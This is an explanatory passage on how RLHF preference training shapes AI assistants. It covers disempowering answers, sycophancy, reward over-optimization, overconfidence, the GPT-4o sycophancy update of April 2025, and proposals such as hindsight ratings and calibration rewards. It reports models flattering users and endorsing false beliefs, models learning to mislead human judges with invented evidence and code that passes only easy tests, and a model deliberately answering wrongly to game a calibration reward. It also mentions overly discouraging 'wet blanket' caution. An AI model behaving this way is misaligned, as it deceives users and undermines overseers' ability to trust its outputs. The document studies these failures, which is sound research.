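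- **Reality distortion** can occur when the AI confirms a doubtful belief, such as a user's conviction that strangers are following them.
- **Value judgment distortion** can occur when a user leaves moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion** can occur when a user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote word for word.

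A language model rated each conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of people's. Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe form, appearing in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

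The researchers then analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it isn't just because people rate conversations about relationships more kindly than those about code.

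Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average where users had acted on the AI's advice against their own values or adopted its value judgments. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI said "it wasn't me" or that they immediately regretted it. But the share was above average where users had adopted false beliefs, and a person who still believes the AI was right has no reason to complain about it.

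The way the researchers identified these cases probably explains part of the contrast. Expressions of regret were among the signs that someone had acted against their values, and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs-down. Someone who quietly regretted a message and never returned to the conversation would not be counted. The signs of adopting a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. Real cases were also rare. The researchers found none involving value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations, so the ratings for that form may come from few people.

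The ratings can't show that users liked the disempowering parts. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Users also chose which conversations to rate. Someone who gets a clear verdict on a painful quarrel may be grateful for the sympathy or for a well-written message. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user found the answer useful, trusted it, or both. Still, if users had noticed the risk and minded it, their ratings should have been lower than average.

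In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, different people had started leaving ratings, or users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

### A reward model that pushed neither way

A reward model trained on thumbs ratings alone might give higher scores to disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had a language model write 3,600 conversations in which a user invited a disempowering answer, for example by asking what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one.

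Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of these 360 prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N of the answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N gives the reward model more influence over the result. Suppose half the answers are disempowering and N is 4. If the reward model always scored disempowering answers below the others, one would be selected only about 6% of the time, because all four answers would have to be disempowering (0.5⁴). If it always scored them above the others, the rate would be about 94%, and if its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the rate would stay at 50%.

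The real reward model behaved much like the indifferent one. As N grew, the share of disempowering answers did not change substantially. So the reward model did not reproduce the preference in the thumbs ratings, but its training for honesty and harmlessness did not make it select against these answers either. For some prompts, it gave the highest score to a disempowering answer when a better one was available.

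The test's limits make a small effect in either direction hard to rule out. Another language model labeled answers as disempowering or not, and its labels were sometimes inconsistent for similar answers. Adding a phrase like "but you know best" could change the label on otherwise identical advice. Random errors like these would make a real trend look flatter. The researchers also chose prompts to provoke disempowering answers, so the results don't show how the reward model scores ordinary conversations.

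### AI raters and written principles

Developers now ask language models as well as people to compare answers, often giving the models written principles to follow. They also create training examples from documents that describe how an assistant should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model specification. In recent research, preference labels come from people, reward models, other AI systems and the model being trained, according to He and colleagues.

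There appears to be no published figure for how much of the feedback used to train the leading assistants comes from AI raters or written principles. Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback "continues to play a central role", but do not say what share of the feedback it makes up. Developers have long disclosed little about such data. Wang and colleagues note that Meta reported using more than a million comparisons to train Llama 2. For Llama 3, it gave only a combined figure of 10 million examples for preference labels and other training data.

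Written principles could make the weights easier to see. A developer can tell an AI rater to prefer an answer that states what is uncertain, even if a more definite one would please the user. This sets the weight on honesty directly instead of leaving it to each rater. But an AI rater's standards may come partly from human preferences, including any preference for assertive or agreeable answers. The rater also sees only the text, so it can't check whether the woman's ibuprofen was safe.

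RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", with the examples of which poem is better and which tone is kinder. For such questions, much of what a developer wants to know is how much raters like an answer. The ibuprofen question is partly like this, since people can reasonably differ over how much explanation they want. But whether the drug is safe with her tablets has a right answer, which a pharmacist could check without knowing which reply anyone preferred.

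## What does training on preference labels change?

Training on preference labels pushes a model towards the answer that scores higher, even when raters only slightly preferred it. The finished assistant can therefore almost always give a kind of answer that only a modest majority of raters chose. Whether this makes the assistant better or worse depends on what raters preferred, what the reward model learned from them, and how hard developers train the assistant to score well on that reward model.

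### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Take the rater who chose the confident answer about ibuprofen over the hedged one 69% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.8 points in reward. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time. Training seeks the highest average reward after subtracting β times the distance from the starting model. If p is the share of confident answers, raising p slightly earns reward at a rate of 0.8 and adds to the penalty at a rate of β × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The best p is the one where the two rates are equal:

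p ÷ (1 − p) = e^(0.8 ÷ β)

With β at 1, the trained model gives the confident answer 69% of the time, exactly as often as the rater chose it. This rises to 83% with β at 0.5 and to more than 99.9% with β at 0.1. At 0.1, the model almost never gives the hedged answer, which won nearly a third of the comparisons. If those votes came from a minority of raters who always wanted the hedged answer, people like them would hardly ever get it.

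The same reasoning works for any number of possible answers:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to" and is used here because the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

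The effect of training also depends on how likely the answer was beforehand. If the starting model gave the confident answer once in 1,000 tries, training would raise that to about five in 1,000 with β at 0.5, and to about 750 in 1,000 with β at 0.1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a general version of this dependence. A model that is nearly certain of an answer whatever the user believes cannot become much more sycophantic, at least under moderate training.

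This exaggeration is also why RLHF works. Raters tend to prefer answers that address the question, and training makes the model give such answers reliably. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) cites a 2022 result in which raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training. The result measures approval, but the larger model fell short largely because it did not reliably do what people asked, which also matters for usefulness.

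### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Reward over-optimization is training that continues to raise the reward model's score after the real quality of the answers has started to fall. The formula above shows how it can happen. Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer to a question:

- A sound answer has a true quality of 1, and the reward model correctly scores it 1.
- A vague answer has a quality of 0 and a score of 0.
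- A wrong but impressive answer has a quality of −2, but the reward model scores it 3.

The starting model gives the impressive wrong answer only once in 1,000 tries. The table shows what happens as training gets stronger (smaller β).

| | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 49.9% | 72.3% | 80.3% | 14.3% |
| Vague answers | 50.0% | 26.6% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
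| Impressive wrong answers | 0.1% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 85.4% |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 2.71 |
| Average quality | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 | −1.57 |

At first, training mostly replaces vague answers with sound ones, and quality rises. Later, the initially rare answers that the reward model overrates become the most common. A developer who watched only the reward model's average score would see steady progress throughout.

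Wang, Liu and Blanchet describe a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that produced this pattern. As training moved a model further from its starting point, its score from the reward model used in training kept rising, but its score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for true quality, rose and then fell. Wang, Liu and Blanchet's own method, which hedges against errors in the reward model, peaked at 1.43 when scored by a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.20 for PPO, a standard training algorithm. Both experiments used a model to measure quality, so neither shows how much worse people would have fared.

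### Which answers does a reward model favour when the user is wrong?

Training increases sycophancy under the same conditions as any other trait. Shapira and colleagues show that, on a question where the user holds a false belief, light training makes a model agree more often if answers that agree have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers of each kind, so a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the effect.

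Raters can therefore penalize glaring errors heavily and still end up with a more sycophantic model. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user's mistake and half correct it. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers are plausible, and raters choose them over a correction 60% of the time. The tenth contains a glaring error, and raters choose it only 1% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a plausible agreeing answer scores about 0.4 points above a correction, and one with a glaring error scores 4.6 points below. The agreeing answers therefore have a slightly lower average score than the corrections, and very light training would make them slightly rarer. But with β at 0.5, the answers with glaring errors almost disappear, the plausible ones become more common, and the total share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 67%.

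Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions with added pressure from a user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's wrong belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so the reward models favoured the correction on most questions despite the user's pressure to agree.

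The researchers then used best-of-N sampling to pick the highest-scoring answer to each question. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, and less likely where it scored correction higher. They had measured this preference for each question using answers from a different model, so the measurement did not guarantee the result. Across all the questions, a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

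These experiments are good evidence about public reward models and the effects of optimizing against them, but weaker evidence about the labels, because the researchers did not ask new raters to compare the answers. Companies' private reward models may also behave differently. For instance, the Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

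### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

If training removes the errors that people notice, the remaining errors should be harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge whether the outputs were correct. The readers could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

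For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from users of Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated raters, who in a pilot study usually wrote two or three easy tests and checked nothing else.

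| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs judged correct | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after training | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

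The outputs were barely more accurate after training. In the middle column, people did worse than chance, even though they earned twice as much for a correct judgment. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so neither group had become careless.

The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the tests people tended to write. In one example, its program passed all of an evaluator's own tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the model misled people much less often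 when it was wrong.

Later work has weakened the evidence from this experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage. They received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could not distinguish a correct answer from a well-argued incorrect one. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that, by an AI's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

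They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training against a general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the score rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. They found that the original researchers had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but did not test whether fixing this would change the result. So the original measurements still show that people can become worse at judging a model when it is trained to score well with a reward model that can't check facts, but they are poor evidence that RLHF usually has this effect when the facts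 are available.

Advice often falls between those two situations. A rater comparing answers about ibuprofen can look up whether the drug raises blood pressure, but not which tablets the woman takes. Training can therefore reward the right answer about blood pressure, but only an answer that seems right about her tablets.

### Confidence the reward model prefers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated why models trained with RLHF tend to state high confidence in almost everything. They asked models to answer common-sense questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before RLHF but clustered near the top afterwards.

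The researchers suspected that the reward models favored confidence, so they attached random confidence ratings to existing answers. The reward models scored each answer twice, once with a rating between 7 and 10 and once with a rating between 0 and 3. They consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher score, whether raters had originally preferred or rejected the answer.

The reward models can't simply have copied this from raters' preferences, because the usual preference datasets contain few answers with a numerical confidence rating. They apparently applied something else they had learned, perhaps a preference for confident wording, to a format that was rare in their training data. *Relying on the Unreliable* found a similar difference between the labels and the reward model in how they treated hedges.

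Leng and colleagues report that ordinary PPO training made calibration worse overall, but for one of their two models, Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons. The effect is therefore less clear than the paper's summary suggests. They tested each model on six sets of questions before and after training, with and without step-by-step reasoning. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that claims 90% confidence on 100 questions and gets 70 right has an error of 20 points.

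Calibration error fell mainly because the model got more questions right. On mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, while calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 98.5% before training and 99.6% after. A user would be better off with the trained model on average, but still could not use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

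Leng and colleagues also show that some of the overconfidence comes from the reward model rather than from RLHF as such. They adjusted a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, then trained Llama3-8B on the same questions with either the ordinary or the adjusted version. On common-sense questions answered directly, calibration error was 22.2 points with the ordinary reward model and 12.1 with the adjusted one, while accuracy was almost the same (77.5% and 77.1%). Scores on a test of general conversation did not fall either. At least for a small model, then, reducing overconfidence did not make the model less helpful.

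### When a model learns only to sound warm

Training can also make a model less accurate without anyone preferring a wrong answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had answers from real conversations with AI assistants rewritten in a warmer style, with the same content as far as possible. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers. This method, supervised fine-tuning, uses no preference labels or reward model.

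The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four tests, with error rates higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. In one illustration, the original model corrects a user who is feeling down and suggests that the Earth is flat, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

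Several checks suggest that warmth caused the rise in errors. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one of them, so training had not simply damaged them. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates stayed about the same or fell. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may have differed in ways other than warmth.

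The experiment is not evidence about preference labels, and according to an earlier version of the paper, the effect appeared without any preference training. It matters here because raters may like a warm tone for its own sake. If they do, a reward model will score warm answers higher, and RLHF could make a model warmer and less accurate at the same time, even if raters never chose a false answer over a true one. Nobody in this study rated which answers they preferred, so this effect of RLHF remains a guess. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and agreement go together in the human writing models learn from, since people often soften the truth to protect a relationship.

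### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that gave users' ratings more influence over GPT-4o, a model that millions of people were using. The update reached ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

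OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written principles and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small shift in weights can have a large effect. For example, the main signal might score a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.8 points higher. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs, the candid answer leads by 0.24 points. With equal weights, the flattering one leads by 0.15. If the starting model gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the share of flattering answers would be 8% under the first weights and 82%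 under the second. OpenAI has not published its weights, so these numbers are only illustrative.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

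The A/B tests measured approval and use through thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people used the model. OpenAI had just added the same kind of thumbs feedback to training, so a model that had learned to get a thumbs-up by flattering people would be likely to pass. OpenAI does not report asking users in the tests whether they trusted the model or whether its advice had helped them.

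User feedback also helped expose the problem, since OpenAI lists it among the signals it monitored in the days after release. This feedback may have been more detailed than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or may have come from people who had seen more of the model's behaviour. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

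This is the best-documented case of a deployed assistant becoming more sycophantic after a company changed how it used ratings, but it is not an experiment. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, and OpenAI said each may have contributed. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version that lacked only the thumbs signal.

Users' own ratings might favour agreement more than hired raters' labels do. A user whose question contains a mistake will often prefer an answer that repeats it, but a hired rater may not share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from the people who wrote the questions produce more sycophantic models, but they have not tested this. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish users from hired raters. They accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but doubt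 that we can learn much from Wen and colleagues' experiment about training on hired raters' judgments.

### What newer models show

In its 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy and hallucination (made-up information) as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. It adds a qualification about "wet blanket" responses, a name that suggests the opposite of flattery. A developer that penalizes agreement too heavily could get a model that discourages good ideas as well as bad ones, and a test that counted only sycophantic answers would record this as progress.

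A model can improve on one kind of honesty without improving on another. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a score of 80.0% for honesty about questions with false premises, up from 76.0% for the best earlier model. On a test of honesty under pressure, the score was 95.4%, the same as before. The share of correct answers on a difficult test of facts rose much more, from about 46% to 70.2%. Better knowledge may itself reduce sycophancy, since a model that is confident in the answer is harder to sway.

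Outside researchers still find plenty of sycophancy in deployed models, as Naveed and Fain did with the default version of GPT-5.4-mini and Conlon and Schwardmann did with an ordinary chatbot. These tests use different questions and definitions, so their results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's or combined to show a trend.

Researchers also cannot tell from results for finished assistants how much of the assistants' behaviour comes from preference labels, because companies change the data, the reward signals, the written principles and the size of the model between releases, and usually report only the combined result. Separating these effects would require comparing two versions of the same model that differ only in the labels or the reward model. Leng and colleagues compared small public models this way, but the companies that could do the same with the leading assistants have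 published few such comparisons.

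## Can training aim at warranted trust?

Trust is warranted when it matches the adviser's reliability. Developers can't train for warranted trust by rewarding high trust ratings, because an assistant can also earn them by sounding sure when it is wrong. The assistant has to give better answers, and users need some way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Researchers and companies have proposed changes to the training signal that might help: collecting ratings after people know how the advice turned out, rewarding stated confidence that matches accuracy, scoring different qualities separately, or training on written principles.

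### Rating advice after the outcome

Someone who rates advice straight away is partly predicting how well it will work, and the advice can distort that prediction. If a shop's chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer will expect to be happy with it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters a likely outcome first. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model plays a customer who talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. The simulation then shows whether the product met the customer's needs before the rater chooses between two conversations. A language model also did the rating, so the training labels did not come from people.

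The researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, they scored the benefit to the customer as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8. As they trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the average benefit fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. When they trained on ratings given with hindsight, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

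The researchers then had 200 people use one of two shopping chatbots, and measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

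Immediate satisfaction ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to choose the better chatbot. People's first ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight correlated significantly with how much they benefited, but their first ratings of the one trained on immediate ratings did not. Liang and colleagues measured satisfaction, not trust or perceived usefulness, but warranted trust would show the same correlation with benefit. The improvement extended beyond shopping to a set of hallucination tests, where the version trained with hindsight averaged 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the version trained on immediate ratings and 0.44 for the original model.

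The shopping simulation had a table of every product's true features, but most advice has no equivalent. A simulator for medical advice would have to predict what happens to a patient. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulator removes the incentive to mislead, because the chatbot's claims do not influence the simulator's prediction. But if the simulator wrongly predicted that ibuprofen was safe with the woman's blood pressure tablets, training would still reward the chatbot for saying "yes, that's fine".

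Developers could avoid simulation by waiting for real outcomes. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked eight people to rate answers from AI assistants. It asked again when a related email suggested they might have acted on the advice. They rated 71 conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first. Their trust rating fell in 32 of these and rose in eight. One participant, an estate agent, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

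The fall in trust was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and would not be significant after correcting for the comparison of five kinds of rating. Answering the same questions repeatedly may also have made people more critical, as one participant reported. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings, so their study shows only that later ratings can differ from immediate ones.

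A user's next message can provide quicker feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that gives a model the user's follow-up, such as a complaint that they had asked for "YES or NO only". If a word in the earlier answer becomes less likely once the model has this message, the method treats that word as part of the mistake. But a follow-up reveals only problems the user noticed. A user who wrongly disputed a correct answer could also teach the model to give in.

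### Rewarding confidence that matches accuracy

A scoring rule is a formula that penalizes a stated confidence once the right answer is known. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time on some type of question. If it states 70%, its penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 when it is right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is wrong. Its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

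| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If p is the chance of being right and q is the stated confidence, the average penalty is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The assistant's stated confidence doesn't affect the first part, and the second part is smallest when q equals p. Overstating and understating confidence by the same amount are penalized equally.

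Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole, because an assistant that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence pays no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

If an assistant states its true chance p of being right, it now earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. At 70%, it earns 0.49, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. The assistant does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance of being right.

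The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that required facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. When rewarded only for correctness, the model reached 63.0% accuracy, with a calibration error of 37 percentage points. Adding the Brier term to the reward reduced the error to 3 points, with accuracy at 62.1%. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the Brier term reduced the error from 46 points to 21 without lowering accuracy. That error is still too large for users to take the model's stated confidence literally.

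A model can be well calibrated without helping users decide which answers to check. A model that is right on 62% of questions would be perfectly calibrated if it gave 62% confidence for every answer. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the model trained with the Brier term would be more confident in the right one about 69% of the time. For the model trained only on correctness, the figure was 50%, no better than chance.

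Putting too much weight on the Brier term can reward a model for answering wrongly. If a developer doubles the weight, a model that states its true chance of being right, p, earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On such questions, it can earn more by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this behaviour in a small model in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Doubling the weight cut accuracy on the hardest two-paragraph questions from 20.3% to 9.6% and reduced it almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems, though it barely changed accuracy on another. Sometimes the model answered "Unknown". With the original weight, accuracy stayed close to that of a model rewarded only for correctness.

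Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, which a developer might want for medical advice. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related reward that works like a bet: a highly confident model gains the most if it is right and loses the most if it is wrong. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the Brier score with the confidence a model expresses in both its reasoning and its answer.

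These methods train models to state numbers, but assistants usually express doubt in words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models used phrases such as "I think" consistently. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it, then calculated the average confidence for each phrase. Within one type of task, these averages were off by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When applied to a different type of task, they were off by 12 to 29 points. A user who had learned from trivia questions how confident an assistant is when it says "I think" could therefore be misled by the same phrase in medical advice.

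None of these experiments tested whether people relied more on correct answers. People might also be less willing to use a calibrated assistant, just as they were less willing to use the medical search engine when it hedged in the first person.

### Scoring usefulness, trust and correctness separately

Scoring usefulness, correctness and trust separately would show developers when an answer is useful but wrong, or correct but not trusted. Nvidia's researchers already score helpfulness and correctness separately and publish their weights, but the two scores rose and fell almost exactly together, and raters did not score trust. The scores might differ more if users rated usefulness and experts checked correctness.

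The later ratings in the browser study suggest that people can separate these qualities to some extent. People raised their ratings of an answer's relevance 18 times and lowered them 36 times, while all 29 changes to clarity ratings were downward. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also asked about usefulness but did not report how those ratings changed.

Developers would also have to decide how to use the trust score. If they added it to the other scores, an assistant could raise its total by sounding more authoritative. Suppose raters give a correct but hesitant answer 4 out of 5 for trust and a wrong but confident answer 5. The trust score would then give the wrong answer a one-point advantage.

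A developer could instead add the points of trust above the midpoint of 3 when experts find the answer correct and subtract them when they find it wrong. The hesitant answer would then gain one point and the confident one would lose two. Even for a developer who can check every answer, this score has an advantage over rewarding correctness alone. No assistant is always right, and the score also rewards an assistant for making its mistakes easier to doubt. Training could achieve this only to the extent that the model has some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. No one appears to have published a test of a model trained on a score that combines trust and correctness in this way.

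### Writing down which reliance is acceptable

Developers can also write down the kind of reliance they want and train an assistant on that description. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic, January 2026) defines acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so depending on Claude for it is fine. If that person has said they want to become a better programmer, Claude should take this into account. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

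The constitution tells Claude to avoid sycophancy, but it also warns against needless caution. Askell and Carlsmith write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and list vague answers and excessive warnings among the failures to avoid. An assistant that followed this advice would probably explain the risk of ibuprofen and ask the woman which tablets she takes, rather than just telling her to see a doctor.

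Outsiders can read and criticize a written principle. Researchers could also test this one by asking people months later whether they are glad they relied on the assistant. But a principle describes what a company intends, and Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution's preface that Claude's behaviour may not always match those intentions. There appear to be no published results on whether this passage has changed how people rely on Claude.

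Reliance also builds up over time. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, point out that training on written principles still generally focuses on individual answers rather than their combined effect over weeks or months. For example, a student might reasonably accept help with each of 50 essays and still regret never having learned to write one.

### When nobody can check the advice

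Personal advice often has no outcome that could show whether it was right. If a man leaves his job on an assistant's advice and is happier a year later, nobody knows how he would have felt if he had stayed. Denton and colleagues describe the same difficulty with long-term effects in general, which are hard to isolate because many other things influence people's lives while they use AI. They add that diary studies and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale.

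Developers can get around part of this problem by randomly giving people one of two versions of an assistant and asking how they are doing six months later. Other influences would roughly average out between the groups. Luettgau and colleagues made this kind of comparison over two to three weeks with people who had discussed their problems with GPT-4o. Such an experiment gives one result for thousands of conversations, so it can help a company choose between two training methods but cannot label each answer.

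Much personal advice also includes facts that someone can check. The man may want to know how much notice he has to give, or how long people in his field usually take to find work. A developer could train an assistant to state its confidence accurately on those questions and leave the decision to him. This would not help when the advice is mostly about values, such as whether he should put his family before his career.

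### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

Someone who prefers a short, reassuring answer may know what they want. Sharma and colleagues allow that users' favourable ratings of potentially disempowering conversations might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They do not consider deferring or losing a skill harmful in itself. For example, people who use GPS can no longer navigate by the stars, but they may be just as able to live by their own values. They also warn that an AI can disempower users by replacing their values with its own, even if the intention is good.

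Ideas about well-being also differ between people and cultures, so Denton and colleagues want developers to state whose welfare they are trying to improve, over what period and according to which values. They do not propose replacing people's immediate preferences with one fixed idea of what is good for them.

The strength of this objection depends on what the developer changes. If an assistant says it is 70% sure, the woman is still free to take the ibuprofen and has a better basis for deciding. But an assistant that withholds comfort from a grieving user to encourage independence is imposing its developer's view of how people should grieve. Under the constitution, Claude is meant to avoid this by raising its concerns and then respecting people's decisions about their own lives.

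Ratings collected after the outcome are less paternalistic, because users judge the advice themselves. But people can judge good advice unfairly when it turns out badly. If a treatment works 70% of the time, three in ten patients who sensibly try it will be disappointed, and some may blame the adviser. Advice with better odds should still get higher ratings on average, unless people punish bad luck much more than they reward good luck. In that case, training would favour advice that avoids reasonable risks.

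### Would users leave?

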